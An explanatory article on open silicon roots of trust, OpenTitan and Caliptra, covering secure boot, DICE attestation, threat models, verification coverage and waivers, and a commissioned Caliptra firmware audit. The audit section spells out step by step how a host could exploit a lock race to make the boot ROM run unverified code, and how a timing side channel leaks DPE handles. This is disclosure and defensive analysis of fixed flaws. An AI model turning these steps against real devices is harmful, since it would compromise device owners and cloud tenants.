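# Verification, security audits and bug disclosure in open root-of-trust projects

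## Open roots of trust and the ways a flaw can be found

A root of trust is the chip, or the block within a chip, that verifies the first code a computer runs and holds the keys that identify the device. A bootloader can check an operating system before starting it, and the operating system can check an application, but no earlier software can check the first program. Manufacturers therefore put that first check in hardware, using a small processor, a short program that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory, and secrets that the rest of the machine cannot read.

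Vendors usually keep root-of-trust designs private. Google began shipping devices with third-party roots of trust in 2009. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), these were "black- or gray-box" parts that gave it little or no access to the source. By 2014, Google had concluded that it needed its own root of trust. Two projects now publish their designs.

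OpenTitan is a design for a complete security microcontroller. Google launched it in 2018 with several partners, including lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge that now stewards the project. Its main version, Earl Grey, is a discrete chip made by Nuvoton. It sits on the circuit board as a separate part, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic units. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chip has shipped in Chromebooks since March 2026, and Google expected to put it into its data centres later in the year.

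Caliptra is a block that a chip company builds into a larger processor. The project began at the Open Compute Project, an industry body where cloud companies share hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium, now hosts its code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists the targets as data-centre CPUs, GPUs, network processors and TPUs (Google's AI chips). Version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server processors as committed users. Caliptra's developers are adapting hardware blocks from OpenTitan, so the same flaw can appear in both. A third project, OpenPRoT, publishes firmware for platform roots of trust, which check the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start.

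### One boot, from reset to attestation

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how Earl Grey boots. At reset, the hardware lets the processor execute only the boot ROM. Nobody can update this code after manufacture, so its developers kept it simple. It does some setup, checks the next stage and jumps to it. The next stage, ROM_EXT ("ROM extension"), is stored in rewritable memory in two copies. The ROM tries the copy with the higher security version first and falls back on the other if the signature check fails.

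Each copy of ROM_EXT comes with a manifest, a header that gives the start and end of the code, the signatures over it and the public keys that should verify them. An attacker could write their own key into the manifest, so the ROM looks for a matching key in one-time-programmable memory, where the "Silicon Creator", the company that set up the chip at manufacture, stored the keys it trusts. The ROM then computes a SHA2-256 hash over the code and any constraints the signer chose, such as a particular device ID. If the signature matches the hash, the ROM makes ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it. ROM_EXT then checks BL0, the first stage that belongs to the chip's current owner, in much the same way, using the owner's keys. The owner cannot alter ROM_EXT, so a second-hand buyer has to trust the Silicon Creator but not the previous owner.

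The public repository is ahead of the chip now on sale, so anyone who wants to study that chip's design has to use the matching earlier version. Under the current documentation, ROM_EXT normally needs two signatures, one from a conventional elliptic-curve scheme and one from ML-DSA-87, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The chip now in Chromebooks uses a different post-quantum scheme, SLH-DSA, and Google plans to use ML-DSA in the second generation.

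Signature checks decide which code may run, but they give no evidence to anyone outside the machine. For that, each stage also takes a measurement (a cryptographic hash) of the next stage before running it. Both projects feed these measurements into a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, which MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues describe in *MJOLNIR* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search root-of-trust code for bugs. The chip starts from a secret unique to it and derives a new secret for each stage. In Caliptra, whose firmware runs as a ROM, then a "first mutable code" stage (FMC), then a runtime, the derivation goes roughly like this, with *f* a keyed one-way function:

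- *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, hash of the FMC, security state of the device, owner's key)
- *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, hash of the runtime)

The FMC passes *s*₂, but not *s*₁, to the runtime. The chip derives a key pair from each secret, and each stage's key signs a certificate that contains the next stage's key and the measurements. Changing one byte of the runtime changes *s*₂ and therefore the key derived from it. Attestation uses these keys to prove to a remote verifier what the device is running. The verifier receives a signed statement from the device, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

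Caliptra holds measurements for the whole processor around it, with each piece of the host chip's firmware storing a measurement of the next piece before running it. Until Caliptra's runtime starts, its ROM can store at most eight measurements. If the host needs more, it must disable attestation until the next cold reset, because the record would be incomplete.

The arrangement matters most when the owner of the data does not own the machine. In confidential computing, a customer runs a workload on a cloud company's processor, and the hardware is supposed to prevent the cloud company from reading it. The workload may include an AI model's weights and its users' prompts. The customer cannot inspect the server, but it can check the attestation before it sends the decryption keys. CHIPS Alliance gives "critical priority" to devices that handle users' unencrypted data, and it wants measurements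 to cover configuration such as debug modes that would let an operator read a tenant's raw registers. If a flaw lets an attacker run altered firmware while the device still reports the approved measurements, the check passes and the customer sends the keys.

### What outsiders can read, and what they cannot

Both projects use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read and change the code and sell products based on it. OpenTitan's partners publish the RTL (the hardware description used to generate a chip's circuits), the verification code that tests it, integration guidelines, and source for the ROM and reference firmware. OpenTitan counts more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language used for the hardware and most of its tests. Caliptra's repositories hold the RTL, ROM, FMC and runtime, each with its own version number, along with public discussion of issues and proposed changes.

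lowRISC's *OpenTitan* states that a company making a working chip from the design must also obtain analog circuits (such as the entropy source, which supplies random numbers), foundry components (such as memories), and vendor-specific software. Most of this is commercial or closed. Project members also receive deliverables and documentation that the public does not.

The boundary for Caliptra is similar. The specification excludes analog circuits, foundry components, physical design countermeasures and testing after manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) tells the integrator, the company that builds the block into its own chip, to swap certain clock and synchronisation cells for ones from its foundry's library, connect its own memories, replace the example bus interconnect with its proprietary one and leave the internals unchanged. But the integrator's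 private logic drives some of Caliptra's security-critical inputs, including the debug state and the bus attribute that identifies who sent a command. Someone who has read all the public code can therefore still miss a flaw in how one company connected the block. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model* addresses this gap by requiring each integrator to analyse and document the threats to its own combination of firmware and hardware.

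The manufacturer also keeps the physical layout and, necessarily, the private signing keys. A reader can compile ROM_EXT from source but cannot sign it for a production chip. The chip itself is also hard to get. lowRISC notes that the Nuvoton and Rivos parts built on OpenTitan "are not open-market parts", and suggests that newcomers start with a simulator or an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers can configure to behave like the design.

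### The attackers the designers have in mind

Whether something counts as a flaw depends on which attackers the design is meant to resist. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* covers people with physical access during manufacture or use, people with remote access, and malicious owners, who might study one device at leisure to attack others like it. The attacks include software bugs, tricking the chip into accepting older and weaker firmware, side channels (reading secrets from power use, timing or emissions) and fault injection (disturbing the chip with voltage, electromagnetic or laser pulses so that it skips or corrupts a step). The attack surface also includes "documentation and design data". OpenTitan publishes both, so including them amounts to assuming that attackers have read them.

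Caliptra's threat model covers fewer physical attacks but in one respect assumes a stronger software attacker. It excludes attacks that open the package or strip the chip's layers, although its table of assets still lists fuse analysis, with shielding the fuses as the countermeasure. Non-invasive fault injection and power analysis are in scope, but CHIPS Alliance offers the countermeasures as a "strong recommendation" and leaves much of the work to the integrator. For the most valuable secrets, the designers assume that the attacker already controls all the replaceable code on the processor, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. The device's root secret is supposed to survive even that, because the hardware keeps it where firmware cannot read it.

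### From RTL to the field

Engineers write and test the RTL, then freeze it and send it for manufacture, a step called tape-out. After tape-out, nobody can change the hardware or boot ROM in that batch, but a signed update can still replace the firmware that runs after the boot ROM. The dates below come from OpenTitan's published project history.

| Point in the chip's life | Earl Grey | Scrutiny that acts there |
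|---|---|---|
| RTL development | 2018 to the RTL freeze of June 2023 | Simulation tests, formal proofs, source audits, research tools, AI agents, attacks on an FPGA copy |
| Tape-out | November 2023 | Last checks before manufacture |
| Validated samples | February 2024 | Laboratory attacks on real chips, certification tests |
| Volume production | February 2025 | The same, plus review of firmware updates |
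| Sale in products | March 2026 | Outside bug reports, advisories, further laboratory work |

The source code stays readable throughout, so auditors, researchers and AI agents can examine it at any point, but how their findings can be used depends on when they make them. Developers could fix an RTL bug found in 2022 by editing the code, but by 2024 the same bug was already in the first chips.

Some flaws show up only late in development. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* explains why the project attacks both FPGA copies and finished silicon, with a shared set of more than 230 tests. FPGA work catches leaks and weak countermeasures while the RTL can still change. A finished chip has different electrical noise, as well as analog defences that the FPGA copy lacks, such as deliberate clock jitter. It also lets testers attack the whole device, whereas FPGA work tends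 to isolate single blocks. Outside laboratories do some of this testing. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes hardware tests that the German research institute is carrying out with Google and lowRISC.

### What counts as a security-relevant bug

Bug counts are easy to inflate or deflate because they depend mostly on the definition of a bug. MacDonald and colleagues, four of whom did their research while at Google, call a bug security-relevant if it either lets an attacker's input violate one of the project's security objectives or omits a countermeasure that the threat model requires. The objectives are the integrity of secure boot and of the protection against old firmware, the secrecy of keys, the separation of privileges, and the availability of the root of trust's services across resets. They added availability to the objectives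 in the projects' own threat models.

CVE-2026-7328 is an example of a direct violation (a CVE number identifies a public vulnerability record). Caliptra's runtime accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege level or the memory address it supplied. An unprivileged part of the chip could therefore halt the service or read and write memory it should not have been able to access. The bug caused no crash or memory corruption, so a tool that waits for crashes would not have detected it. Finding it required knowing which callers Caliptra is supposed to trust.

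It is harder to agree on whether a missing countermeasure counts as a flaw. OpenTitan's code stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight binary digits, so one flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval. The code also repeats some checks immediately after they succeed, in case a glitch made the processor skip the first one. Leaving out such a protection does not help a remote attacker, but it may help someone with physical access to the chip and a pulse generator. MacDonald and colleagues label these omissions "defense in depth" bugs and count them together with the direct violations. They do not require a demonstrated attack on real hardware for either kind.

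Caliptra maintainers judged findings from the tool and its rivals without knowing which tool had produced each one. Of the 56 findings that at least two maintainers reviewed, the main reviewer accepted 41 as security-relevant and the second accepted 24. The second reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own. The authors rechecked the 26 disputed findings against the source code and threat model and ruled that 20 were real. That seems right under their definition, but an operator deciding whether to patch tonight might reasonably side with the second reviewer. A total that includes missing countermeasures also can't be compared directly with a count of CVEs.

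Whether open designs are safer depends on two questions. The first is whether publication leads people to find flaws that a vendor's own engineers and hired laboratories would have missed. The second is whether finding a flaw helps the owner of a chip already sold, whose boot ROM and circuits nobody can change, or only the buyer of the next one.

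## What the projects publish about their verification

The engineers who write these designs are the first to look for flaws in them. Before tape-out, they do design verification, which means testing or proving that the hardware meets its specification. OpenTitan publishes its test plans, its test code and a dashboard of scores. Caliptra publishes fewer figures, but the tests for its processor core run largely on free tools.

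### How OpenTitan tests a block

OpenTitan verifies its hardware at three levels: single blocks such as the AES encryption unit, the Ibex processor core, and the whole chip. Engineers test the blocks most closely, because a simulation of one block runs quickly and they can steer it into rare situations. At chip level, they mostly check the connections between blocks by running short C programs on the simulated processor.

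Work on a block starts with a test plan, written in a format that a script can read. The plan lists the tests engineers intend to write, each tied to a feature in the specification, and the situations those tests must produce at least once. Designers, software engineers and a security architect review the plan, and the script later matches each run's results to it.

Most of the tests are constrained-random. An engineer writes rules for what counts as a valid input, and the simulator picks random inputs that obey them. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so someone with the same code, simulator and seed can replay a failure. To check the block's output, the testbench (the code around the simulated block) runs the same inputs through a reference model, a separate implementation of the same function. A component called the scoreboard compares the two outputs. This works less well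 for illegal inputs, since the scoreboard would have to predict every kind of error. Engineers usually write specific tests for those, and check that the block reports an error instead of locking up or exposing secrets.

Engineers also write assertions, which are statements that must hold throughout a run, such as "every output has a known value after reset". A simulator checks an assertion only for the inputs it is given. Formal property verification uses a mathematical tool to prove the assertion for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions. A wrong assumption can hide a bug, so reviewers have to approve the assumptions too.

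Every night, a regression reruns the tests. OpenTitan's guideline is 100 seeds for each random test, a number it admits to having chosen arbitrarily.

### What the coverage figures count

Random testing has no natural end, so engineers use coverage to decide when they have tested enough. Coverage is the share of the design or the plan that the tests have exercised, and OpenTitan uses several kinds.

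| Coverage | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Line | Lines of RTL that ran in simulation |
| Branch | Outcomes of each "if" or similar choice that the simulation took |
| Condition | Combinations of true and false inside a compound condition |
| Toggle | Bits that changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 |
| State machine | States that the block entered, and the transitions between them |
| Assertion | Assertions that the tests triggered |
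| Functional | Situations on the engineers' own list |

The simulator derives the first five kinds of coverage from the RTL automatically. OpenTitan measures toggle coverage mainly on a block's inputs and outputs, because it considers full toggle coverage of internal signals very difficult and not particularly useful. Functional coverage takes more work because someone has to think of each situation and write it down, such as a write request arriving when a queue is already full.

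OpenTitan uses a single AND gate to explain why it wants both code coverage and functional coverage. If a test sets the two inputs to 00 and then to 11, every signal has been both 0 and 1, and code coverage reaches 100%. An OR gate would have given the same outputs, so the test has not shown which gate is there. A functional coverage point that combines inputs with outputs would reveal that the test is incomplete. Functional coverage can also mislead. If the design has two AND gates feeding an OR gate, and the engineer lists only the situations for the first AND gate, functional coverage can reach 100% while half the circuit is never exercised. Only code coverage will reveal this.

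### The stages and their thresholds

OpenTitan tracks the design of each block from D0 to D3 and its verification from V0 to V3. The suffix S marks an extra stage for security countermeasures. The table combines OpenTitan's stage definitions with its more detailed *Signoff Checklist*.

| Design stage | Verification stage | Simulation coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| D0: RTL not yet working | V0: testbench and plan incomplete | None |
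| D1: main function works, ports and registers defined | V1: plan reviewed, basic tests pass | None |
| D2: all features present and frozen | V2: all planned tests written and passing, 90% of nightly runs pass | 90% code, 90% or 70% functional |
| D2S: all countermeasures present | V2S: all countermeasure tests pass | Same as V2 |
| D3: design complete, automated code checks clean | V3: all bugs closed, every run passes | 100% code and functional, with waivers |

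The stage definitions require 90% functional coverage at V2, while the checklist requires 70%. Both texts are in an older mirror of the repository, so OpenTitan may have reconciled them since. For blocks that rely on formal proof, V2 requires proofs of 90% of the properties, 90% code coverage and 75% "cone of influence" coverage, which is the share of the logic that can affect at least one assertion. V3 requires 100% for all three.

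These thresholds are normal for the industry. Chattar (2020), an engineer at the chip designer Arm, gave a sign-off target of 95% line and branch coverage, with an explanation for everything missed. OpenTitan's V3 is similar, because "100% with waivers" means the tests have reached each item or someone has excused it.

The engineer who maintains a block proposes each promotion by editing a text file in the repository, and others can object during public review. Security sign-off also involves a security council, which reviews the block's list of countermeasures and decides whether the RTL that implements them also needs review. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* describes D2S as much more work than V2S because D2S includes a security audit. The review of the V2S tests is optional.

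The table in OpenTitan's *Hardware* lists V3, the highest verification stage, only for some versions of two timers, the serial port, the general-purpose pins and the HMAC unit, which computes keyed hashes. Most other blocks have a version at V2S, including nearly all the cryptographic blocks. One entry for the life-cycle controller, which governs access to test and debug functions, lists a finished design (D3) but only early verification (V1). One V2S entry for the I2C bus controller does not cover operation with several controllers on the same bus.

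### AES from plan to dashboard

The AES unit encrypts and decrypts data in 16-byte blocks. According to OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification*, it defends against power analysis by masking, which splits secret values into random shares so that power use does not depend on the secret. It also has countermeasures against faults in its control logic. An earlier version went into the first Earl Grey chip, and all three versions in the stage table are at design stage D2S and verification stage V2S.

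OpenTitan's *AES DV document* describes a typical test. The testbench generates a queue of messages with random settings, splits each into 16-byte blocks of random data and feeds them to the simulated unit. Depending on the run, it either waits for each result before sending the next block or sends blocks as soon as the unit can accept them. The scoreboard encrypts or decrypts the same data in software and compares the results once the message is complete. By default it uses OpenSSL or BoringSSL 80% of the time and a separate C model for the rest, so a hardware error is unlikely to go unnoticed for long because one model has the same error.

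The nightly report for 23 July 2026, lowRISC's *aes masked*, maps the results to the plan. It covers one run of each test:

- V1: every test passed.
- V2: 16 of 17 tests passed. The exception, a long stress test, hit a three-hour time limit.
- V2S: 15 of 16 passed. The exception was *aes_fi*, a fault-injection test.
- V3: the only test, which resets the unit at random during a stress run, failed.

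The failed test, *aes_fi*, is only one of 16, but fourteen items in the security part of the plan depend on it, and for five of them it is the only test. These include the "sparse" encoding of the unit's main state machine, which guards its states against flipped bits in the same way as OpenTitan's special values for "true" and "false". The log records that the scoreboard counted four messages instead of five, but it does not record a wrong ciphertext. The mistake could be in the testbench as easily as in the hardware.

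The public dashboard adds up a much larger set of runs. These are some of lowRISC's figures:

| Block | Runs | Passing | Code coverage | Functional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, masked | 1,110 | 91.6% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Key manager | 653 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| KMAC (keyed hashing), masked | 540 | 62.4% | 74.5% | 85.6% |
| Debug module | 368 | 89.9% | 88.7% | 52.4% |
| Controller for the analog-to-digital converter | 233 | 58.4% | 96.1% | 13.6% |
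| Whole chip | 2,005 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 99.5% |

Much of the coverage seems to come from repeating tests. lowRISC (2026) recorded 35 test runs and 65.3% functional coverage in a nightly run of the unmasked AES unit on 2 April 2026. The dashboard lists 97.3% for the same unit after 1,110 runs. The additional runs probably come from weekly regressions, since lowRISC's *aes masked* (2026), a weekly report from March, lists 50 runs of the basic test instead of one.

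OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims that functional, code and assertion coverage all stay above 90% for individual blocks and for whole designs, but 15 of the 43 dashboard rows with coverage figures have at least one of the three below 90%. The FAQ also reports more than 40,000 tests a night, while the rows of the Earl Grey dashboard add up to about 23,800, although the larger number may include other designs.

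The nightly runs test the main development branch, where engineers are still adding features, so weak results there don't show that the chip in Chromebooks is badly tested. OpenTitan keeps separate results for the AES version that went into Earl Grey. The weak nightly results are more useful to an outsider deciding where to look for bugs in the current code. A debug module with half its planned situations untested would be a reasonable place to start.

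### Whether the dashboard is current

OpenTitan's older page, *Design Verification Dashboard*, contains only a notice that the project will rework it. The reports site behind it no longer seems to be updated, since its "latest" check of AES coding style, OpenTitan's *AES Lint Results* (2024), dates from April 2024. A newer page, OpenTitan's *Design Verification Data*, links to the working dashboard. The copy of the summary table used here is undated, but the AES report from July 2026 shows that lowRISC was still publishing new results then.

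OpenTitan describes details of individual tests, progress against the plan, and the causes of failures as being for members. However, the nightly AES report contains all three and can be read without membership. The summary shows that some AES tests fail, but not that one of them checks the fault countermeasures.

### How engineers record waivers

A coverage score depends on what engineers leave out of the denominator. They record these exclusions in files that the simulator reads, and the public repository holds many of them. In OpenTitan's directory for the whole chip, for example, several files exclude inputs that the chip ties permanently to one value. The project's rules call for a written reason for each exclusion and approval from the designer. The reason starts with one of five labels:

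- UNR, for code that no input can reach
- NON_RTL, for code that exists only to help the simulation
- UNSUPPORTED, for features that this version does not offer
- EXTERNAL, for items that another testbench covers
- LOW_RISK, for items that are very hard to reach and, in the team's judgement, not worth the effort

The last label matters most to a security reviewer because it rests on an opinion about risk. The simulator provides some protection against stale exclusions by storing a checksum with them. If the code changes, the exclusion stops applying until someone reviews it again.

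OpenTitan's engineers can also waive items on the sign-off checklist. The *HMAC Checklist* marks the nightly regression "Done w/ waivers" and notes that the engineers run it locally. The *ENTROPY_SRC Checklist*, for the block that supplies random numbers, marks the planning of standard test categories as done but lists security, power and debug as exceptions. That item belongs to V1, and the block has since reached V2S, which requires tests of its countermeasures. Some checklists do not match the stage table. In the *OTBN Checklist*, for the big-number arithmetic unit, several V2 items read "Not Started", although the table puts version 1.1.0 at V2S. Someone may have reset the list for version 1.2.0, which is at V0.

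The reasons for the largest waivers are not public. When the project prepared Earl Grey's engineering sample, two blocks fell short of the required 90% coverage. OpenTitan's *Releases* reports 81.5% coverage and a 71.7% pass rate for the debug module, and 76.4% coverage and a 48.8% pass rate for the USB device. The project went ahead on the grounds that it knew the implications and had mitigations, but the document that explains them is in the "partner domain". The sign-off reviews for that release are also in internal documents. *Releases* also discloses that late fixes to one block left 67 errors in a previously clean analysis of signals that cross between clocks.

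### What Caliptra publishes

CHIPS Alliance's front page for Caliptra has a section for test dashboards but gives no coverage figure for Caliptra's own RTL, which includes the logic that controls who may use the keys. OpenTitan publishes scores for the blocks that Caliptra adapted, but those scores describe the blocks before any changes or integration into Caliptra.

There is much more detail about VeeR EL2, the processor core inside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Verification* describes tests that run automatically on GitHub whenever someone proposes a change. In one group, a generator called RISCV-DV writes programs of random instructions. Each program runs on both a simulation of the core's RTL and a software model of how a RISC-V processor should behave, and the test fails if the two records differ at any step. Other tests check single parts of the core, or its switching between privilege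 modes. CHIPS Alliance notes that a stream of random instructions does not always reproduce the changes that interrupts and debug requests can make to the core's registers from outside.

The core's public coverage dashboard shows results for proposed changes that are still open. CHIPS Alliance removes the data when it accepts or rejects a change, so readers can't use the dashboard to look up the coverage of the version in a particular chip.

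### A missing check at 100% coverage

A simple command handler shows the main limit of these figures. Suppose the specification lets only privileged callers use it, and the engineer forgets to enforce that:

```
handle(caller, command, address, value):
    if command == READ:
        return memory[address]
    if command == WRITE:
        memory[address] = value
        return OK
    return UNKNOWN_COMMAND
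```

Three tests are enough to reach 100% line and branch coverage, even though any program on the chip can still read and overwrite the memory. One test sends a READ, one sends a WRITE and one sends a command that does not exist, all from a privileged caller. Together they run every line and take both outcomes of each of the two "if" statements.

Adding the missing line at the top, "if the caller is not privileged, return DENIED", gives the handler six branch outcomes, and the same three tests reach five of them. Branch coverage falls to 83%, so the safe version scores lower than the vulnerable one. Coverage only measures code that exists, so it can reveal an untested check but not a missing one.

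The other measures help only a little. Toggle coverage would show that the *caller* input never changed during the tests, but if the tests picked callers at random, that warning would disappear and the flaw would remain. Functional coverage could include the case "an unprivileged caller sends a WRITE", but the simulator would count it as covered whether the handler refused the write or carried it out. To catch the bug, the scoreboard or an assertion has to require a refusal, and an engineer will add that requirement only after realising that these callers should have no access. Caliptra's CVE-2026-7328 was a missing check of this kind. OpenTitan acknowledges that ordinary verification may miss security holes and says it is looking for other ways to find them. Researchers have built information-flow tools partly for this purpose.

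A line counts as covered once it has run, even if the test then fails. In an AES run from 10 June 2024, OpenTitan recorded 98.2% branch coverage but only 151 passes out of 1,602. Interpreting a coverage figure therefore requires knowing the pass rate and how good the checks are that decide whether a test passes.

### Why coverage says little about injected faults

Ordinary simulation runs the RTL as written. Fault injection makes the circuit depart from that code, for example by flipping a stored bit or forcing a state transition that the code doesn't allow. A single run without injected faults can cover a line completely without showing how that line behaves after a bit flips.

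The number of possible faults is also far too large to try one by one. If a small block has 1,000 stored bits and a test lasts 1,000 clock cycles, an attacker could flip any bit in any cycle, which gives a million possible single faults and about 500 billion pairs. The AES plan includes several tests that inject faults in simulation, but they can try only a sample of these faults, and line or branch coverage does not measure what fraction they have tried. Fault-analysis tools examine the possible faults more systematically.

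Fault countermeasures also complicate coverage measurement. Code that responds to an impossible state never runs in normal operation, so the tool that looks for unreachable code may correctly label it unreachable, and engineers may then exclude it from the coverage score. OpenTitan's V2S checklist requires engineers to put back any countermeasure logic they excluded earlier and regenerate the list of unreachable code, because an injected fault can reach that logic.

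Simulation is even less suited to measuring side-channel leakage. In the AES plan, the test for key masking is an ordinary stress test, which passes if the unit produces the right ciphertext. This is a useful check because masking makes the circuit more complicated and easier to get wrong, but a unit that leaked its key through its power use would also pass.

### What an outsider can rerun

OpenTitan publishes almost everything needed to repeat its block tests, but not the simulator. The AES document gives a one-line command for running a test, and the nightly report prints the seed for each failure. A university or chip company with the right licence could replay the failed *aes_fi* run and work out whether the fault lies in the hardware or the testbench. Others could not run the test, because the 2026 AES regressions use Cadence's Xcelium, a commercial simulator. The older methodology names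 Synopsys's VCS for sign-off, and the formal proofs also need commercial tools. OpenTitan's own public system for checking proposed changes could not run these simulations because they need a commercial simulator, so the team ran a daily job on its own machines.

An outsider without a licence for the commercial simulator can still run the software and watch the hardware respond. OpenTitan supports Verilator, a free simulator, and Renode, a free emulator, and it supplies ready-made files that load the design onto an FPGA board. Each block is also supposed to have a basic software test that runs on all of these platforms. An outsider can use them to try an attack on the boot code or confirm a suspected bug. Reproducing the dashboard's coverage percentages requires the commercial simulator, because the file that defines what to measure is in a format specific to it, so most readers cannot check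 those figures.

Anyone can copy the repository for Caliptra's processor core, run the Verilator-based tests and produce a coverage report with free tools. The repository also stores pre-generated random programs in case the generator fails. Verilator's report covers lines, signal toggles and functional points, and it can mark each line of source code with the number of times the tests reached it.

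## Commissioned reviews of the source code

Before the first full release of Caliptra, Microsoft hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to read the firmware and look for ways to attack it. According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on version 0.9 between 16 August and 14 September 2023, with support from two colleagues.

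The review covered the boot ROM, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The RTL was out of scope, but the consultants read parts of it to understand the hardware the firmware relies on. They also looked briefly at the elliptic-curve circuits and found none of the common mistakes they checked for. Microsoft set nine objectives, including determining whether an attacker could bypass the firmware checks, whether measurements could silently go missing, and whether the fault countermeasures were sound.

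Part of the firmware implements a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, and only the group's members could read the latest draft. The consultants' main obstacle was that they had to audit the open code against an outdated version.

### The 26 findings

The table counts the entries in the review's list of findings. DPE, the DICE Protection Environment, is a service that derives identities for other parts of the chip. Libcaliptra is a C library for software that communicates with Caliptra.

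| Component | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPE | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| ROM | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Drivers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FMC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| General | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Libcaliptra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 26 |

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), which announced the results, gives the same total but calls all 26 findings "vulnerabilities", although 13 were informational and the consultants stated that such findings were not current vulnerabilities. These include a code comment that swaps two parameters, and outdated libraries that only the build and test tools use. The other 13 had a risk rating of low or above. The consultants found one of these in October, when they came back to check the fixes, so the first pass produced 12.

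### How the ROM could verify one image and run another

Caliptra's ROM checks firmware by hashing it and comparing the result with a hash in the image's table of contents. In version 0.9, it computed these hashes on the SHA-512 accelerator, a circuit that the rest of the processor could also use. A lock was supposed to stop both sides from using it at once. Before each hash, the ROM ran a test that amounts to this:

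```
if lock_is_taken() and host_holds_lock():
    try again
else:
    use the accelerator
```

The logic seems sound. If the lock was free, the ROM has just acquired it, and if it was taken but the host did not hold it, it must already belong to the ROM. But the two conditions come from two separate registers, which the ROM reads one after the other. An attacker who controlled the host's firmware could change the answer in between:

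1. The attacker takes a genuine signed image, moves the genuine code to a later position in the file and puts malicious code in its place. The table of contents still lists the original positions, sizes and hashes.
2. The host takes the lock before the ROM's first read, so the lock appears taken.
3. The host releases the lock before the second read. The host no longer appears to hold it, so the ROM goes ahead.
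4. The host takes the lock again and makes the accelerator hash the genuine code at its new position.
5. The ROM reads the result, which the hardware allowed even while the host held the lock. The hash matches the table, and the ROM runs the malicious code.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because ownership of the lock can change after the ROM checks it. Kisliakov and colleagues rated the risk high, although the attack needs careful timing. A second flaw made the attack easier. The hardware gave Caliptra the lock at startup, but the ROM released it after each of the eight hashes it computed for an image. If the ROM had kept the lock throughout, the host could not have interfered.

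Caliptra's developers fixed both problems by moving image verification to a separate SHA-512 circuit that the host cannot reach. The consultants had also advised them to remove the host's access to the shared accelerator. At the retest the host still had access, but the ROM used the accelerator only for a self-test.

The timing of the review mattered more for these flaws than for most, because they were in the boot ROM. The review did not prevent similar flaws later, such as the one in ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 that OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* describes.

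### A false ancestor in the identity tree

DPE had the most findings. Other parts of the processor use this service to obtain keys and signatures based on the device's identity. DPE keeps a tree of "contexts", each holding a measurement of a piece of software. A context's key depends on its own measurement and those of all its ancestors, so a verifier can tell what the context was derived from.

In version 0.9, DPE stored up to 24 contexts in numbered slots. Each context recorded the slots of its parent and children. When a caller deleted a context, DPE emptied its slot but did not update these records elsewhere in the tree.

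In one attack, a malicious component creates context A, derives B from A, and derives C from B. It then deletes only B, so C still lists B's slot as its parent. Later, another component creates a context, and DPE puts it in the empty slot. If the malicious component then asks DPE to certify a key for C, DPE follows the parent records and includes the other component's measurement, so the certificate attests to an ancestor that C never had. The leftover records of children allowed a related attack, in which one component could delete another's contexts.

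The consultants rated this flaw as medium because an attacker can misuse only contexts created after the deletion. The high-risk DPE flaw was simpler. Whenever a caller added a child context, DPE overwrote two settings on the parent that affected the keys of its other children. If this happened after a component had fetched its certificate but before it signed a challenge, the signature would not match the certificate and attestation would fail. The developers fixed it by deleting two lines. Any test that added a child would have run both lines, so line coverage could not have exposed the mistake.

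Another medium-risk flaw leaked the secret 16-byte handles that callers use to refer to their contexts. DPE checked handles with an ordinary comparison, whose running time depends on how much of a guess is right, so an attacker could measure that time and work out a handle byte by byte. Under ideal conditions this takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸ for the whole handle at once. The attacker could use a stolen handle only to impersonate software in the same part of the chip, because DPE also checks where each command comes from.

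### Rust and the unsafe blocks

Caliptra's developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong memory. In NCC Group's experience, such errors cause most vulnerabilities in embedded systems. The consultants strongly approved of the use of Rust and called Caliptra's memory safety "quite strong".

Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections inside blocks marked "unsafe", which firmware often needs to access hardware registers. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many for the consultants to read in the time available, so they prioritized the ones an outsider could reach through the command interface or the firmware-loading code. Most of those used fixed or tightly limited values and posed no risk. Kisliakov and colleagues do not give the exact number of blocks or the share they read.

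The consultants found one case of memory corruption, in an unsafe block. The ROM kept a log of measurements in 1,024 bytes of memory. Before adding an entry, it checked that the entry would start within the log, but not that it would end there. In the consultants' example, each entry takes 60 bytes, so the eighteenth starts at byte 1,020 and passes the check. Its last 56 bytes overwrite the start of the next log. The consultants rated the flaw low risk, without determining what an attacker could gain from it.

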